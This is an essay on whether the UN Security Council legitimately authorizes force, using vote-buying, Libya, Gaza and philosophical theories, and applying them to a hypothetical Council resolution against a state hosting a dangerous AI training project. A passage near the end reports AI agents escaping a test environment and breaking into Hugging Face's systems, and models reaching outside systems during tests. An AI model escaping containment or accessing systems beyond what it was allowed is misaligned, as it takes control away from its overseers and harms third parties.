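All these surveys measure support for a war, which isn't the same as believing that the Council has a right to decide on it. In *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (2015), Martin Binder and Monika Heupel looked for that belief among governments by coding the judgments that UN members expressed about the Council in General Assembly debates between 1991 and 2009. Negative judgments far outnumbered positive ones, and governments complained more about procedure, such as who sits on the Council and how openly it works, than about its results.

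Speeches in these debates probably exaggerate the discontent, because diplomats who are satisfied with the Council have little reason to say so, and the debates attract states that want to reform it. But the study makes it hard to claim that governments seek the Council's approval because they admire how it decides. Voeten's explanation doesn't depend on admiration, since people can treat the Council's approval as a commonly recognized line even if they dislike the Council.

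### Votes for sale

Approval is weaker evidence if the sponsor paid for it. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker, in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), compared the aid developing countries received while they held elected seats with what they received before and after. American aid rose by 59 per cent during a country's term, and UN aid by 8 per cent. The increase was greatest in years when the Council was prominent in the news, and it disappeared soon after the country left the Council.

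The timing makes it unlikely that the extra money reflected a sudden increase in need. It doesn't show that the United States bought particular votes, and some of the aid may have bought only access or goodwill. But a Council member that will soon need the sponsor's help is not a good source of independent judgment about the sponsor's proposal.

The vote to authorize the 1991 Gulf War is the best-known case. On 29 November 1990 the Council adopted resolution 678, which authorized states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January. Twelve members voted in favour, Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained. James Baker, the American Secretary of State, had met his counterparts from the Council's members one by one, and wrote in his memoirs of "cajoling, extracting, threatening, and occasionally buying votes". China's foreign minister got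 a meeting at the White House the day after the vote, which was valuable to China so soon after the killings around Tiananmen Square. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that his "no" would be the most expensive he ever cast, and the United States cut its aid to Yemen.

Such payments weaken the evidence that approval provides, as the worked example shows. Suppose a generous offer makes the rival approve action against 80 per cent of real threats and 60 per cent of false ones. Its approval then raises the probability that the threat is real to 0.57, about as much as the friend's approval does without payment. A citizen who doesn't know about the offer will still put the probability at 0.89, so the sponsor has a reason to keep the payment secret.

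Everyone knew that Iraq had invaded Kuwait, but it was unclear whether to fight or give sanctions more time. The payments made the votes less informative on that question. But the sponsors also made concessions in the text. The Soviet Union wanted Iraq to have a last chance to withdraw, and the resolution gave Iraq more than six weeks. Such a concession doesn't make the votes less informative in the way a payment does, because it changes what the members are approving.

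Bribery is less of a problem for the pact theory, because states that accepted payment for their agreement can still expect the other side to keep to it. In February 1991 the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped without marching on Baghdad. President George H. W. Bush later gave the limits of the UN mandate as one of his reasons. He had others, including the prospect of a long occupation, but the war did end roughly where the states had agreed it would.

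### Libya and the stretched mandate

The powers disagreed about the limits on the use of force in Libya. In early 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on Benghazi, the centre of a rebellion against him, and the Arab League asked the Council for a no-fly zone. On 17 March the Council adopted resolution 1973, which authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

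The public heard about the vote. In Mikulaschek's sample of 162 newspapers from 38 countries, all published on the day the bombing began, 88 per cent reported the authorization and 44 per cent mentioned that the vote was not unanimous.

A month later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote in a joint article that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. NATO went on bombing until October, when its aircraft struck the convoy he was fleeing in, and rebels caught and killed him. The three governments argued that civilians would be in danger as long as he could give orders. That argument was reasonable in March, when his army was outside Benghazi, but much weaker by the autumn, when the rebels were besieging his home town, Sirte, with NATO's help. Chu notes that the resolution arguably didn't cover the airstrikes that led to regime change, so one could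 count Libya among the wars that only NATO approved.

The approval was also weak evidence of the danger. In 2016 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that the British government had failed to recognize that the threat to civilians was overstated, and that a limited intervention in Libya had drifted into a policy of regime change. Some defenders of the intervention reply that nobody can know what would have happened in Benghazi without it.

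Russia and China cited Libya when they began vetoing draft resolutions on Syria that October. They may have wanted to protect the Syrian government anyway, but their complaint makes sense under both theories. In Voeten's terms, a superpower that goes beyond the agreed line gives the others less reason to agree to a line next time. In the worked example, a rival that expects the sponsor to stretch any mandate will refuse even when it believes the threat is real. Suppose it now approves action against only 10 per cent of real threats and 1 per cent of false ones. Its approval would still be strong evidence, putting the probability of a real threat at 0.91, but the citizen would hardly ever see it. She would learn almost nothing from a refusal, which would leave the probability at 0.48.

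### Gaza

On 17 November 2025 the Council adopted resolution 2803, on Gaza, by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The United States had drafted it to carry out President Trump's plan for ending the war between Israel and Hamas. The resolution welcomed a "Board of Peace", chaired by Trump, to oversee the territory's administration and rebuilding. It also authorized an international force, whose tasks included disarming Hamas and other armed groups. The board and the force are authorized until the end of 2027 unless the Council decides otherwise.

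The United States already had the ceasefire and Israel's agreement to the plan, but it needed other countries' soldiers. Several governments that were considering sending troops, including Indonesia's, wanted a UN mandate first. Claude, Voeten and Thompson would all have expected this. The government of a Muslim-majority country would have struggled to justify to its public sending troops to disarm Palestinians at Washington's request alone.

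China and Russia abstained, but both criticized the text as vague and said it gave Palestinians too small a role. They said they let it through largely because Arab states and the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, supported it. They had abstained on Libya after a similar request from the Arab League. These abstentions look like the surprising approval that Chapman considers so informative, but if a rival abstains out of deference to the region, its abstention mostly duplicates the information in the region's own support. The calculation that combined two members' votes assumed that they judged independently, so a citizen who counts both the region's support and the rival's abstention that way will be too confident.

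The regional governments' support may therefore have been the more useful evidence. But those governments also had their own interests, since they wanted an end to the fighting and good relations with Trump. Hamas rejected the resolution, and nobody held a vote among the people of Gaza.

The Board of Peace also took on a wider role than the Council had approved. When Trump formally launched it in January 2026, its charter did not mention Gaza and gave it a general role in resolving conflicts. The Council's resolution gives the Board no authority outside Gaza, but a reader who knew only that the Council had welcomed the Board could easily think it had approved the wider role.

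### Evidence and the right to decide

The surveys and the diplomacy show that the Council's approval changes what people believe and what governments are willing to do. It therefore gives coercion some *perceived* legitimacy, but less than the Council's defenders often suppose, because NATO's endorsement affects American opinion more and the Arab League's affects Egyptian opinion more. This evidence cannot establish *normative* legitimacy.

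Public approval of a Council resolution doesn't establish the Council's right to authorize force, partly because people can be wrong about who has the right to decide, as most Europeans were for centuries about the divine right of kings. The surveys on the Council are also mostly of people in countries that might intervene or help. They can show how a resolution affects opinion in those countries, but the Council needs a right over the people whose country the soldiers enter.

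Even a perfectly reliable signal would not by itself entitle the Council to coerce anyone. A good doctor's opinion gives a patient an excellent reason to have an operation, but it doesn't entitle the doctor to operate if the patient says no. If Chapman is right, the Council's approval similarly gives people a reason to think that the threat is real, and that reason loses its force for anyone who has better evidence. Engineers at the data centre who had tested the model thoroughly and found it harmless could discount the vote. If the Council had a right to rule, in Buchanan and Keohane's sense, the host would have a reason to comply even if the Council were wrong about the model.

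Perceived legitimacy can still matter morally. If approval persuades the host's soldiers not to fight, or persuades neighbours to open their borders to refugees, fewer people will die, and a coalition that could get approval without sacrificing much would be wrong not to try. But this reason would apply equally to seeking approval from anyone else people trust, such as NATO, the Arab League or a popular king.

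## Can so unequal a body have the right to authorize force, and the sole right?

Critics who call the five permanent members an oligarchy can accept that the Council's approval changes minds and still deny that the Council may permit anyone to invade. Their argument concerns who gets to decide:

1. A body has the right to permit coercion only if it gives the people subject to that coercion a fair say.
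2. The Council gives five states a permanent advantage that the others can't remove, and each of the five can exempt itself from enforcement.
3. A body with these features doesn't give people outside the five a fair say.
4. So the Council has no right to permit coercion.

The second premise describes the Charter accurately. The dispute is over whether permitting coercion requires giving its targets a fair say, and what would make that say fair.

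### What is unfair about the Council?

One answer starts from the idea that people no longer stand as equals if some have power over others. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that democratic authorization solves this problem, because people remain in control of power that depends on their consent. The state hosting the data centre authorized the Council once, by joining the UN, but now has no control over the five permanent members.

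But it isn't obvious who should be equal to whom. One vote per state would give Tuvalu's 10,000 or so people as much say as India's 1.4 billion. The five permanent members govern about a quarter of humanity, most of it in China. Chesterman (2025), in *Untied Nations?*, points out that the UN's group of Western states has about a seventh of the world's people and a third of the Council's seats, while Africa and Latin America have no permanent seat. But he asks whether the Council needs to be representative, or whether that would make it less effective. The African Union opposes the veto in principle but, "as a matter of common justice", wants it for the two permanent seats it seeks. That would be fairer to Africa, but it would make every authorization harder to get.

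Even a perfectly representative Council could outvote the host state. The host's lack of a seat is no more unfair than a defendant's lack of a seat on the jury. The procedure is unfair because a host with a permanent seat could have vetoed the use of force against itself.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) suggests a different complaint. In the tradition he revived, people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master. Because the Council decides for itself what threatens the peace, and no court has a general power to overrule it, states without a veto live under a power they can't control.

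Abolishing the Council wouldn't free weaker states from domination, since stronger states could still attack them and would no longer have to persuade anybody first. But the Council can make a weak state's position worse. Without it, a threatened state can look for allies, whereas a Chapter VII decision can oblige every possible ally to join an embargo against that state. The complaint about domination is therefore strong only when the five permanent members agree.

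Exempting the five also conflicts with the principle that rules should apply to everyone. Gerry Simpson's *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) calls such arrangements "legalized hegemony", in which a few powerful states have a superior status that the others recognize and that carries legal privileges and duties. He traces the practice back to 1815. Thakur (2010), in *Law, Legitimacy and United Nations*, objects to an order in which Western states make, interpret and enforce the rules and developing countries merely receive them. China, a non-Western state, also has a veto, but that doesn't help most developing countries.

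How much selective enforcement matters depends on what the Council is enforcing. If the police arrest other burglars but never the mayor's sons, a burglar can fairly complain, but he still has no right to keep what he stole. Iraq was in a similar position after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The ban on aggression already applied to Iraq, and it had no right to keep Kuwait just because a permanent member would have escaped punishment for a similar invasion.

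The data centre's host may have broken no rule. The Council has made a new rule for it, and members with a veto know that nobody can apply that rule to them without their agreement. People who make rules only for others have less reason to make them carefully. So partiality counts more against the Council when it creates a duty than when it enforces one the target already had.

### Reasons for keeping the veto

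Defenders of the veto reply that peace matters as well as equality. If the Council could order force against a great power, it might start a world war while trying to keep the peace. Chesterman calls the veto the "Faustian bargain" that made the UN possible. Scherz and Zysset criticize the Council's membership, but in *The UN Security Council, Normative Legitimacy and the Challenge of Specificity* they still think that including the major powers is probably the only way to bind them to the ban on force.

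The Korean War shows some of the danger. In June 1950 the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council because the Nationalists still held China's seat, so he wasn't there to veto the resolution that recommended military help for South Korea. By the end of the year, soldiers under the UN flag were fighting the army of the People's Republic of China. The United States would probably have defended South Korea anyway, and China entered only after American-led forces had advanced far into the North. Still, the Council had backed one side in a war that drew in a great power that had no part in the decision.

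Great powers have mostly avoided open war with each other since 1945, but the Council may not be the reason. Buchanan and Keohane (2011), in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, observe that nuclear weapons and changing attitudes to war could also explain the decline in destructive wars over that period.

Even if the veto prevents great-power wars, that justifies only part of the veto power. A veto over force against Russia or its closest allies might avert a nuclear war, but China's veto of the UN mission in Guatemala surely didn't. The argument also doesn't explain why Britain has a veto and India doesn't, since both have nuclear weapons.

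Another defence is that the veto protects weak states. Chesterman reports the view of the Chinese international lawyer Cai Congyan that small states have good reason to fear the great powers, so inaction can be the lesser evil. Most governments are more likely to be the target of a coalition than to lead one, so they gain from a rule that lets very few combinations of members authorize an attack.

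However, the veto protects a weak state only if a permanent member cares enough to use it, so the weak state still depends on the favor of a stronger one, such as Russia or the United States. The protection also works only if other states accept that a veto forbids them to attack. Cai's argument therefore supports the Council's monopoly on authorizing force more than its right to authorize it.

Scherz and Zysset give a careful version of the claim that no available body would do better. They think an institution is legitimate if it gives people sufficient reasons to comply that are compatible with everyone's equal autonomy. They want the Council to answer to everyone subject to its decisions, not only to the states that delegated power to it, but they doubt that its membership can be reformed soon. They conclude that, given the importance of peace and assuming that no fairer body could do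 the job as well, unequal membership is "not a completely delegitimising feature".

They also see the difficulty with this reply, since an institution may itself help keep better alternatives out of reach. They insist that powerful states' unwillingness to change shouldn't create obligations for others. The five can block any amendment to the Charter, so they are like a company that has bought up its rivals and then defends its prices by saying that nobody else sells the product. Customers who need the product still have a reason to buy it. The lack of an alternative likewise gives states a good reason to use the Council and not to wreck it, but it doesn't entitle the five to obedience.

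### Authority without a vote

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz rejected the demand for a fair say more directly. His "normal justification thesis", set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people better follow the reasons they already have by obeying it than by relying on their own judgment.

Benbaji (2015), in *Legitimate Authority in War*, illustrates the thesis with two siblings who hire an arbitrator to settle a dispute over an inheritance. Both siblings are biased. If the arbitrator is less biased, they will come closer to a fair division by accepting the ruling, and neither needs a vote on it. The ruling gives them a *pre-emptive* reason, one that replaces some of their other reasons instead of adding to them. The arbitrator has already weighed the siblings' arguments, so a sibling who weighed them again alongside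 the ruling would count them twice.

On Raz's view, the Council could have authority over some states and not others. The governments that want to seize the chips are like the siblings. They are frightened, may have AI companies of their own to protect, and rely on their own spies. They would probably launch fewer mistaken attacks if they waited for agreement from states that don't share their fears.

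Each chip exporter might be willing to stop selling if the others did, but not if it would lose the business to them. A binding embargo lets them all stop at once, which none could arrange alone.

The host has less reason to defer to the Council. It is biased in favour of its own model, but the Council's members include governments that want to take its chips. The Council also doesn't have to hear the host's engineers, and it can rely on intelligence that the host never sees.

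Scherz and Zysset add that Raz's test depends on what reasons people really have, and people often disagree about that. A host that believes its model is harmless will also think the Council has judged badly. Scherz and Zysset therefore put more weight on features of the Council's procedure that both sides can check, such as how openly it works and deliberates.

The veto also makes the Council's refusals a less reliable guide than its approvals. When a permanent member blocks a draft resolution to protect an ally, deferring to that veto doesn't help a coalition act on the reasons that apply to it, so on Raz's view the coalition has little cause to defer.

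### The right to approve and the sole right

Buchanan and Keohane accept that the Council is unjust in some ways but think it can still be legitimate. They argue that people disagree about what global justice requires, and that progress towards it needs working institutions, which would fail if everyone waited for them to be just before supporting them.

They judge institutions by what they call the Complex Standard. An institution shouldn't persistently violate basic human rights, its practice shouldn't depart grossly from its declared goals, and it should bring benefits that people couldn't get without it. It should also provide reliable information, be open enough for outsiders to hold it to account, and be able to revise its goals. They don't require an institution to meet every criterion in full, but its claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of the first three it meets and the better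 it meets them.

In 2011 they rated the Council poorly on openness because its members negotiate in secret, though they conceded that great powers might never agree in public. They also rated it poorly on accountability, because no court reviews its decisions and permanent members face few consequences for misusing the veto. They rated it higher on revising its goals, since it had come to give human rights more weight. They thought it had generally avoided serious abuses in the measures it controlled, but had betrayed its goals in Bosnia and Rwanda. For evidence of its benefits, they relied mainly on studies showing that peacekeeping works. They concluded that the Council was arguably legitimate, though highly flawed.

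The evidence of benefits is weaker than it looks. Peacekeepers usually arrive with the host government's consent, so their success is weak evidence that the Council should authorize invasions. Buchanan and Keohane were also assessing decisions about force rather than peacekeeping. The record on sanctions is worse. Thakur suggests that many sanctions regimes are legal but illegitimate because they harm civilians. Since the 1990s the Council has tried to reduce that harm by aiming most sanctions at named people and particular goods.

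The Council's record has not improved since 2011. In 2022 the United States promised to use its veto only in "rare, extraordinary situations", then cast at least six over Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025, by Chesterman's count. In 2024 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the Council's failure to act had "severely — perhaps fatally" damaged its authority. However, the General Assembly decided in 2022 to debate every veto within ten days, which adds a little political pressure against using it. Most of the Council's failures are also failures to act, and Buchanan and Keohane think these threaten its claim to be the only body that can authorize force more than its right to authorize force at all.

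Their argument against the monopoly concerns humanitarian intervention and runs roughly as follows:

1. The Council has repeatedly failed to authorize justified interventions against genocide and similar crimes, and nothing suggests that this will change.
2. It has little prospect of improving much, because it is barely accountable and the veto is entrenched.
3. If an institution keeps failing at one of its main purposes, obstructs others who would pursue that purpose, and is unlikely to improve, others may try to create a better one, provided that they have a reasonable chance of success and the risks are acceptably low.
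4. At least one better institution meets these conditions.
5. So the Council doesn't have exclusive legitimacy over humanitarian intervention, and others may try to build an alternative.

Rwanda is the strongest evidence for the first premise. Buchanan and Keohane put the death toll of the 1994 genocide at 500,000 to 800,000 and think the Council's inaction contributed to it. The fourth premise depends on their proposals, such as agreements by which democracies invite intervention in advance.

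Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion goes slightly too far, because permission to build an alternative doesn't include permission to intervene before it exists. People living under a king who has the sole right to make laws may campaign for a parliament, but they can't issue laws of their own until the parliament exists. The argument might therefore show only that the Council's monopoly need not last. A more direct case against the monopoly today is that victims can't wait for a new institution.

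That case is also hard to apply to the data centre. Bystanders in Rwanda could see people being murdered, whereas the coalition would be acting on a forecast of what someone might later do with a model. The Council's failure to stop genocides is some reason to distrust its refusals in general, but it isn't evidence that the Council has been too slow to authorize preventive attacks.

### Why yes and no can count differently

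If Buchanan and Keohane are right, a coalition with the Council's approval has a presumption in its favour, but one without it may still be justified. Similarly, if either parent can allow a child to go on a school trip, the mother's permission is enough, but the father can still give his if she refuses.

The voting rule is a reason to treat the Council's approval and its refusal differently. Approval requires five governments that are often rivals to refrain from vetoing, while a refusal may reflect the wishes of just one. Approval also usually comes with a mandate, and other states can hold the coalition to its terms.

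But the oligarchy argument gives critics good reason to discount only some of the Council's refusals. If fourteen members support a draft and one vetoes it, the draft fails only because of the privilege that the argument condemns. A draft that lacks the nine votes it needs, as the one on Iraq did in 2003, would fail even in a Council without vetoes, so the argument gives no reason to discount that refusal.

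If several bodies can authorize force, a strong state can ask the Council first, then a regional organization, then a group of friendly states, and stop when one approves. Suppose it can ask four bodies, which judge independently and each wrongly approve one bad war in ten. The chance that at least one approves a given bad war is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 per cent. The state can also choose bodies it expects to agree. Chesterman recalls Richard Falk's warning that the Council could become a "law laundering service" for power politics, and having several bodies to choose from would make such laundering easier.

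Hehir (2011), in *A Response to "Precommitment Regimes for Intervention"*, asks who decides that the Council's inaction is indefensible. The Council may have refused for good reasons. Governments sincerely disagreed about whether intervention would help in Darfur, and members that don't care can always claim to be prudent. If the coalition decides which refusals count, a refusal constrains it only when it wants to be constrained. Thakur similarly fears that subjective judgments of legitimacy will replace objective law as the basis for action.

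These worries support a moral rule of exclusivity even for people who dislike the five. Let *p* be the share of unapproved wars that would be justified, *B* the harm that a justified war prevents on balance, and *H* the harm that an unjustified one causes. If everyone obeys it, a complete ban on unapproved wars does more good than harm when:

(1 − *p*)*H* > *pB*

If one in five unapproved wars would be justified, banning them all is better unless a justified war prevents more than four times as much harm as an unjustified one causes. That may sometimes be true. For example, stopping the Rwandan genocide could have saved more lives than are lost in many small unjust wars.

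The calculation also assumes that the only choice is between a complete ban and no ban. Suppose that 20 of 100 unapproved wars would be justified, and that *B* and *H* are equal. A narrow exception that let through 15 of those 20 but only five of the 80 unjustified wars would be better than the complete ban. Outsiders would need to check whether a case met the exception. Mass killing leaves evidence such as refugees, satellite images and graves, but outsiders could inspect little of a half-trained AI model, and the governments most alarmed by it may also be competing with its developers. An exception for dangerous models would be much easier to abuse than one for genocide, so the argument for deferring to the Council's refusals is considerably stronger in the data-centre case than in Rwanda.

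Even where the Council's refusal doesn't forbid force, it could still raise the standard of evidence for using it. A coalition that has failed to get nine votes should need better evidence than one that never had time to ask, and it should have to make that evidence public. This would make it harder to shop around for permission without forbidding every rescue that one permanent member opposes.

### Does a just war need anyone's permission?

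Some philosophers think the search for the right authority is a mistake. Traditional just-war theory requires a war to have a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention and a reasonable chance of success, and to be necessary and proportionate. Augustine and Aquinas considered authority especially important because many lords and princes claimed a right to fight. They had in mind a sovereign ruler, but a modern version of the theory might give that role to the Council.

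Parry (2017), in *Legitimate Authority and the Ethics of War*, distinguishes two meanings that the requirement of legitimate authority may have. The first is that a war is wrong unless a legitimate authority wages it. The second is that people who fight for such an authority may do things that would otherwise be wrong, such as killing enemy soldiers in an unjust war.

Jeff McMahan, Cécile Fabre and others deny that the Council has either right. They think the moral principles that govern violence between individuals also govern war. Under these principles, a person who threatens others unjustly can lose the right not to be killed, and harming innocent people may be permissible if it prevents much greater harm. On this view, permission is unnecessary if the principles justify every act of violence in a war, and can't justify the war if they don't. Fabre concludes that even individuals "can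 have the right to go to war". Reitberger (2013), in *License to kill*, reaches a similar position from the right of self-defence and the protection of basic human rights.

Fabre asks whether America's part in the Second World War would have been unjust if President Roosevelt had gone ahead without the consent of Congress or the public. It seems absurd to say so. But her view is a problem for the Council's defenders whether the Council refuses a war or approves one. If the model is harmless and the guards at the data centre have threatened nobody, eleven votes on the Council can't make it right to shoot the guards.

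*Fabre's Crusade for Justice* objects that Fabre's view would permit far more wars than the traditional theory does, including "subsistence wars", which poor people might fight to secure what they need to live. Braun, who defends Aquinas's approach, argues that giving every individual a right to wage war undermines the tradition's concern with restraint. Fabre's defenders can answer that the other conditions for a just war still apply. An armed individual with a good cause usually has no reasonable chance of success, and so may not start a war.

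A better reply begins from the fact that people who start wars are often wrong about their cause. Fabre's principles specify when a war is just, given the facts, but not who should act when the facts are in dispute. Benbaji uses Raz's thesis to answer that second question. Politicians may seek fame or power through war and usually bear little of the risk. The people the war is supposed to benefit know better than politicians what the promised good is worth to them, and those who will pay for the war are likely to object if it is unnecessary. Leaders who respect a veto by these groups will therefore start fewer unjust wars.

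Benbaji can also explain the Roosevelt case. A veto from these groups doesn't make a just war unjust. It normally makes it wrong for the leaders to fight that war, but not when public opinion is clearly mistaken, as it would have been about Hitler.

Parry thinks followers of Fabre could accept a similar requirement. If Angela attacks Vicky, and Vicky is competent to decide and refuses Rachel's help, it seems wrong for Rachel to use force on Vicky's behalf. Consent matters even between individuals, so it can matter in war even if no special morality applies to states.

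Neither argument singles out the Security Council. Benbaji and Parry would ask the people whom the war is meant to help, and Benbaji would also ask those who will pay for it. The Council matters more if a coalition claims to fight in the name of the whole world, as the allies did against Iraq in 1991 under the UN's name. Benbaji holds that nobody may fight in a group's name without its authority. No other body with the legal power to authorize force has a better claim to speak for all states. A coalition therefore needs that authority if it says it is saving humanity from a dangerous model, but not if it says it is defending only itself. In the first case, the oligarchy argument is a reason to doubt that the Council's approval is enough.

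### What the arguments support

In law, an authorization can permit a coalition to act, make retaliation against it unlawful, and oblige third states to help and the target to comply. The moral arguments support some of these effects much more strongly than others.

The duty on third states has the best support, since Raz's thesis fits the chip exporters well. The Council's inequality matters little to them as long as the embargo applies equally to exporters in the five permanent members. Scherz and Zysset would still demand better procedures when the Council makes general rules for every state, as it did on terrorist financing in 2001, because such rules restrict states' autonomy more widely than a single embargo does.

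Support for the permission to attack is more qualified. On Buchanan and Keohane's view, the Council's approval creates a presumption that the coalition may act. Fabre's principles imply that this presumption fails if the people the coalition attacks have done nothing to lose their rights. The argument that the veto prevents great-power war shows why the five permanent members should be able to block an attack, but it doesn't show that an attack is right when they allow it.

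Protection from retaliation depends on whether the coalition is acting justly. Buchanan and Keohane think that others should presumptively not interfere with a legitimate institution's proper activities, which would give third states a reason to stay out. But if the guards know that the model is harmless, it is harder to see why they should let armed strangers in because the Security Council has voted for it.

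The host's duty to comply has the least support, unless the host already had a duty to stop, as Iraq did when it occupied Kuwait. The host would have a new duty to give up its chips only if the Council were reasonably impartial and a better judge of the model than the host is. The Council could strengthen its claim by letting the host's engineers see and answer the evidence before the vote. Without such a hearing, a host that has tested its model carefully may have prudent reasons to surrender the chips, but the Council's order alone gives it little moral reason to do so.

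## What could the Council order against an AI project?

Nothing in the UN Charter prevents the Security Council from treating an AI project as it has treated nuclear and chemical weapons. As Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) points out, the Charter's rules concern effects rather than particular technologies. A sponsor who wrote out the resolution against the data centre in full might include six paragraphs:

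1. The Council *determines* that the model is a threat to international peace and security.
2. It *decides* that the host state must suspend training and, within fifteen days, declare its advanced chips, its training runs and the results of its safety tests.
3. It *decides* that the host must admit inspectors and surrender the chips to them.
4. It *decides* that all states must stop supplying the host with chips and computing services, and must freeze the assets of the company that is training the model.
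5. It *decides* that all states must cut the data centre's connections to foreign networks.
6. It *authorizes* willing states to use all necessary measures if the host has not complied after sixty days.

A draft resolution as a whole needs nine votes and no veto. A member may ask for a separate vote on one paragraph, but the sponsor can refuse. Members who dislike a paragraph therefore try to get it removed during negotiations, as China and Russia did with the permission to use force in the draft on the Strait of Hormuz.

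### Finding a threat to the peace

The Council can find a threat to international peace and security without proof that anyone has done wrong. In 2014 it unanimously found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was such a threat, though it responded by asking for help rather than coercing anyone.

The sponsor still has to persuade the other members that the danger is real. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea just five days after its first nuclear test, in October 2006. North Korea had announced the test, and seismic stations had recorded it. A training run gives off no such signal. Satellites can show a large building with a large power supply, but not what the chips inside are computing. Testers would have to use the model to learn whether it could help someone make a pathogen, and the host could refuse to let them.

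Even with access, governments have no agreed test to apply. When the Council met on AI on 23 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

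The best public evidence that AI systems can threaten security comes from accidents. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, and that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached outsiders' systems during tests. These incidents make the general claim much easier to argue, but they are weaker evidence about the model in the example, since hacking a website is different from designing a pathogen, and a secretive company wouldn't publish its accidents.

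The sponsor would also have to decide whom to blame. A private company is training the model, and under the law of state responsibility a company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited cases, such as when the company acts on the government's instructions. In an Article 39 determination, the Council can describe a situation without naming a culprit. It can't avoid the question entirely in paragraphs 2 to 5, because there it has to choose whom to give orders to. One model is Resolution 1267 of 1999, which imposed sanctions on the Taliban for sheltering Osama bin Laden and didn't depend on a finding that they had ordered his attacks. The Council could similarly hold the host state responsible for what it lets a company do on its territory.

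Blame is hardest to assign for a cyberattack. Security Council Report notes that investigators who trace an operation to a particular device may still not know who ordered it. An AI agent might also carry out an attack that nobody ordered.

The Council can also blame the wrong party. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, it unanimously condemned the Basque group ETA for the attack because the Spanish government had said ETA was responsible. The bombers were Islamists. The error did little harm because the resolution imposed no sanctions, but it shows that all fifteen members can vote for a resolution based on one government's claim.

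### Disclosure and inspection

The Council made its most ambitious disarmament demand of Iraq. In April 1991, weeks after a coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, it adopted resolution 687 by twelve votes to one, with two abstentions. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. It had fifteen days to declare what it had. A new UN commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then inspected its sites and supervised the weapons' destruction.

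The inspections worked better than most people believed at the time. After the 2003 invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq's ability to build a nuclear weapon had decayed since 1991. But Iraq had hidden its biological weapons programme until 1995. It had also destroyed many weapons in secret without keeping good records, so it couldn't later prove they were gone.

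The data centre's host would have a worse version of this problem. Inspectors can count chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from a few factories with sales records. But the model is only a file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. The host could delete the model in front of the inspectors and still be unable to prove that no copy exists. Inspectors could therefore verify compliance with a demand for the chips much more easily than with a demand for the model.

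It isn't clear who would carry out inspections. The IAEA already had nuclear inspectors in 1991, but the UN has no equivalent for AI. Its scientific panel assesses published evidence and has no right to enter a data centre. Many of the people who know how to test advanced models work for rival AI companies, or for governments that want their own companies to win. The host would have reason to fear for its secrets. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership.

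A host can also refuse to comply. Iraq accepted resolution 687 because it had just lost a war and the formal ceasefire depended on its acceptance. North Korea, which had not been defeated in a war, expelled its last nuclear inspectors in 2009.

### Embargo, frozen assets and cut connections

Paragraph 4 follows the pattern of resolution 1718, which the Council adopted against North Korea in October 2006. That resolution banned the supply of heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology and luxury goods, ordered states to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in the weapons programmes, and required North Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons. North Korea rejected it and tested five more nuclear devices by 2017, although the Council kept adding sanctions. No UN panel has monitored those sanctions since a Russian veto in 2024.

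A chip embargo might work better than the sanctions on North Korea, because North Korea could make its own plutonium, while hardly any country can make advanced AI chips. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan. Taiwan isn't a UN member, so Article 25 doesn't oblige it to comply, but it has voluntarily followed UN sanctions, including those on North Korea.

However, the embargo would come too late to stop the model in the example, because a host that already has its chips can finish a training run of a few months without buying more. It would mainly delay the next model. The embargo would also have to cover computing services, as paragraph 4 does, because the company could otherwise rent chips in another country over the internet. Governments would then have to require their cloud companies to identify their customers and find out roughly what those customers are computing.

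The asset freeze would require a list of people and companies. A committee of all fifteen Council members usually decides by consensus whom to add, so even an elected member can block a listing, although it cannot block a resolution alone. The evidence would have to connect each person to the project, which could be difficult for engineers who worked on only one part of the model or investors who own shares through a fund. Those listed would have weaker protection than Kadi eventually got, because the ombudsperson's office set up after his case handles only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list.

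For paragraph 5, the Council could rely on Article 41, which mentions interrupting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Security Council Report notes that this wording offers at least textual support for measures against digital networks. Cutting the connections would keep foreign customers from using the model and might contain an agent that had started attacking other computers. It wouldn't stop the training, which needs electricity and data but no outside connection. It could also disconnect nearby hospitals and banks unless the data centre had its own cables.

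### Force

Paragraph 6 is the most likely to get the draft rejected. China and Russia accepted resolution 1718 only after its text specified that the measures came under Article 41, so that nobody could read it as permission to attack. A sponsor who wanted the embargo might have to give up the landing force.

Members would probably also demand better evidence for force than for an embargo, and the memory of 2003 would make them more demanding. That February, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented intelligence on Iraq's weapons to the Council. Some members weren't persuaded, and much of the intelligence, including the claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories, turned out to be false.

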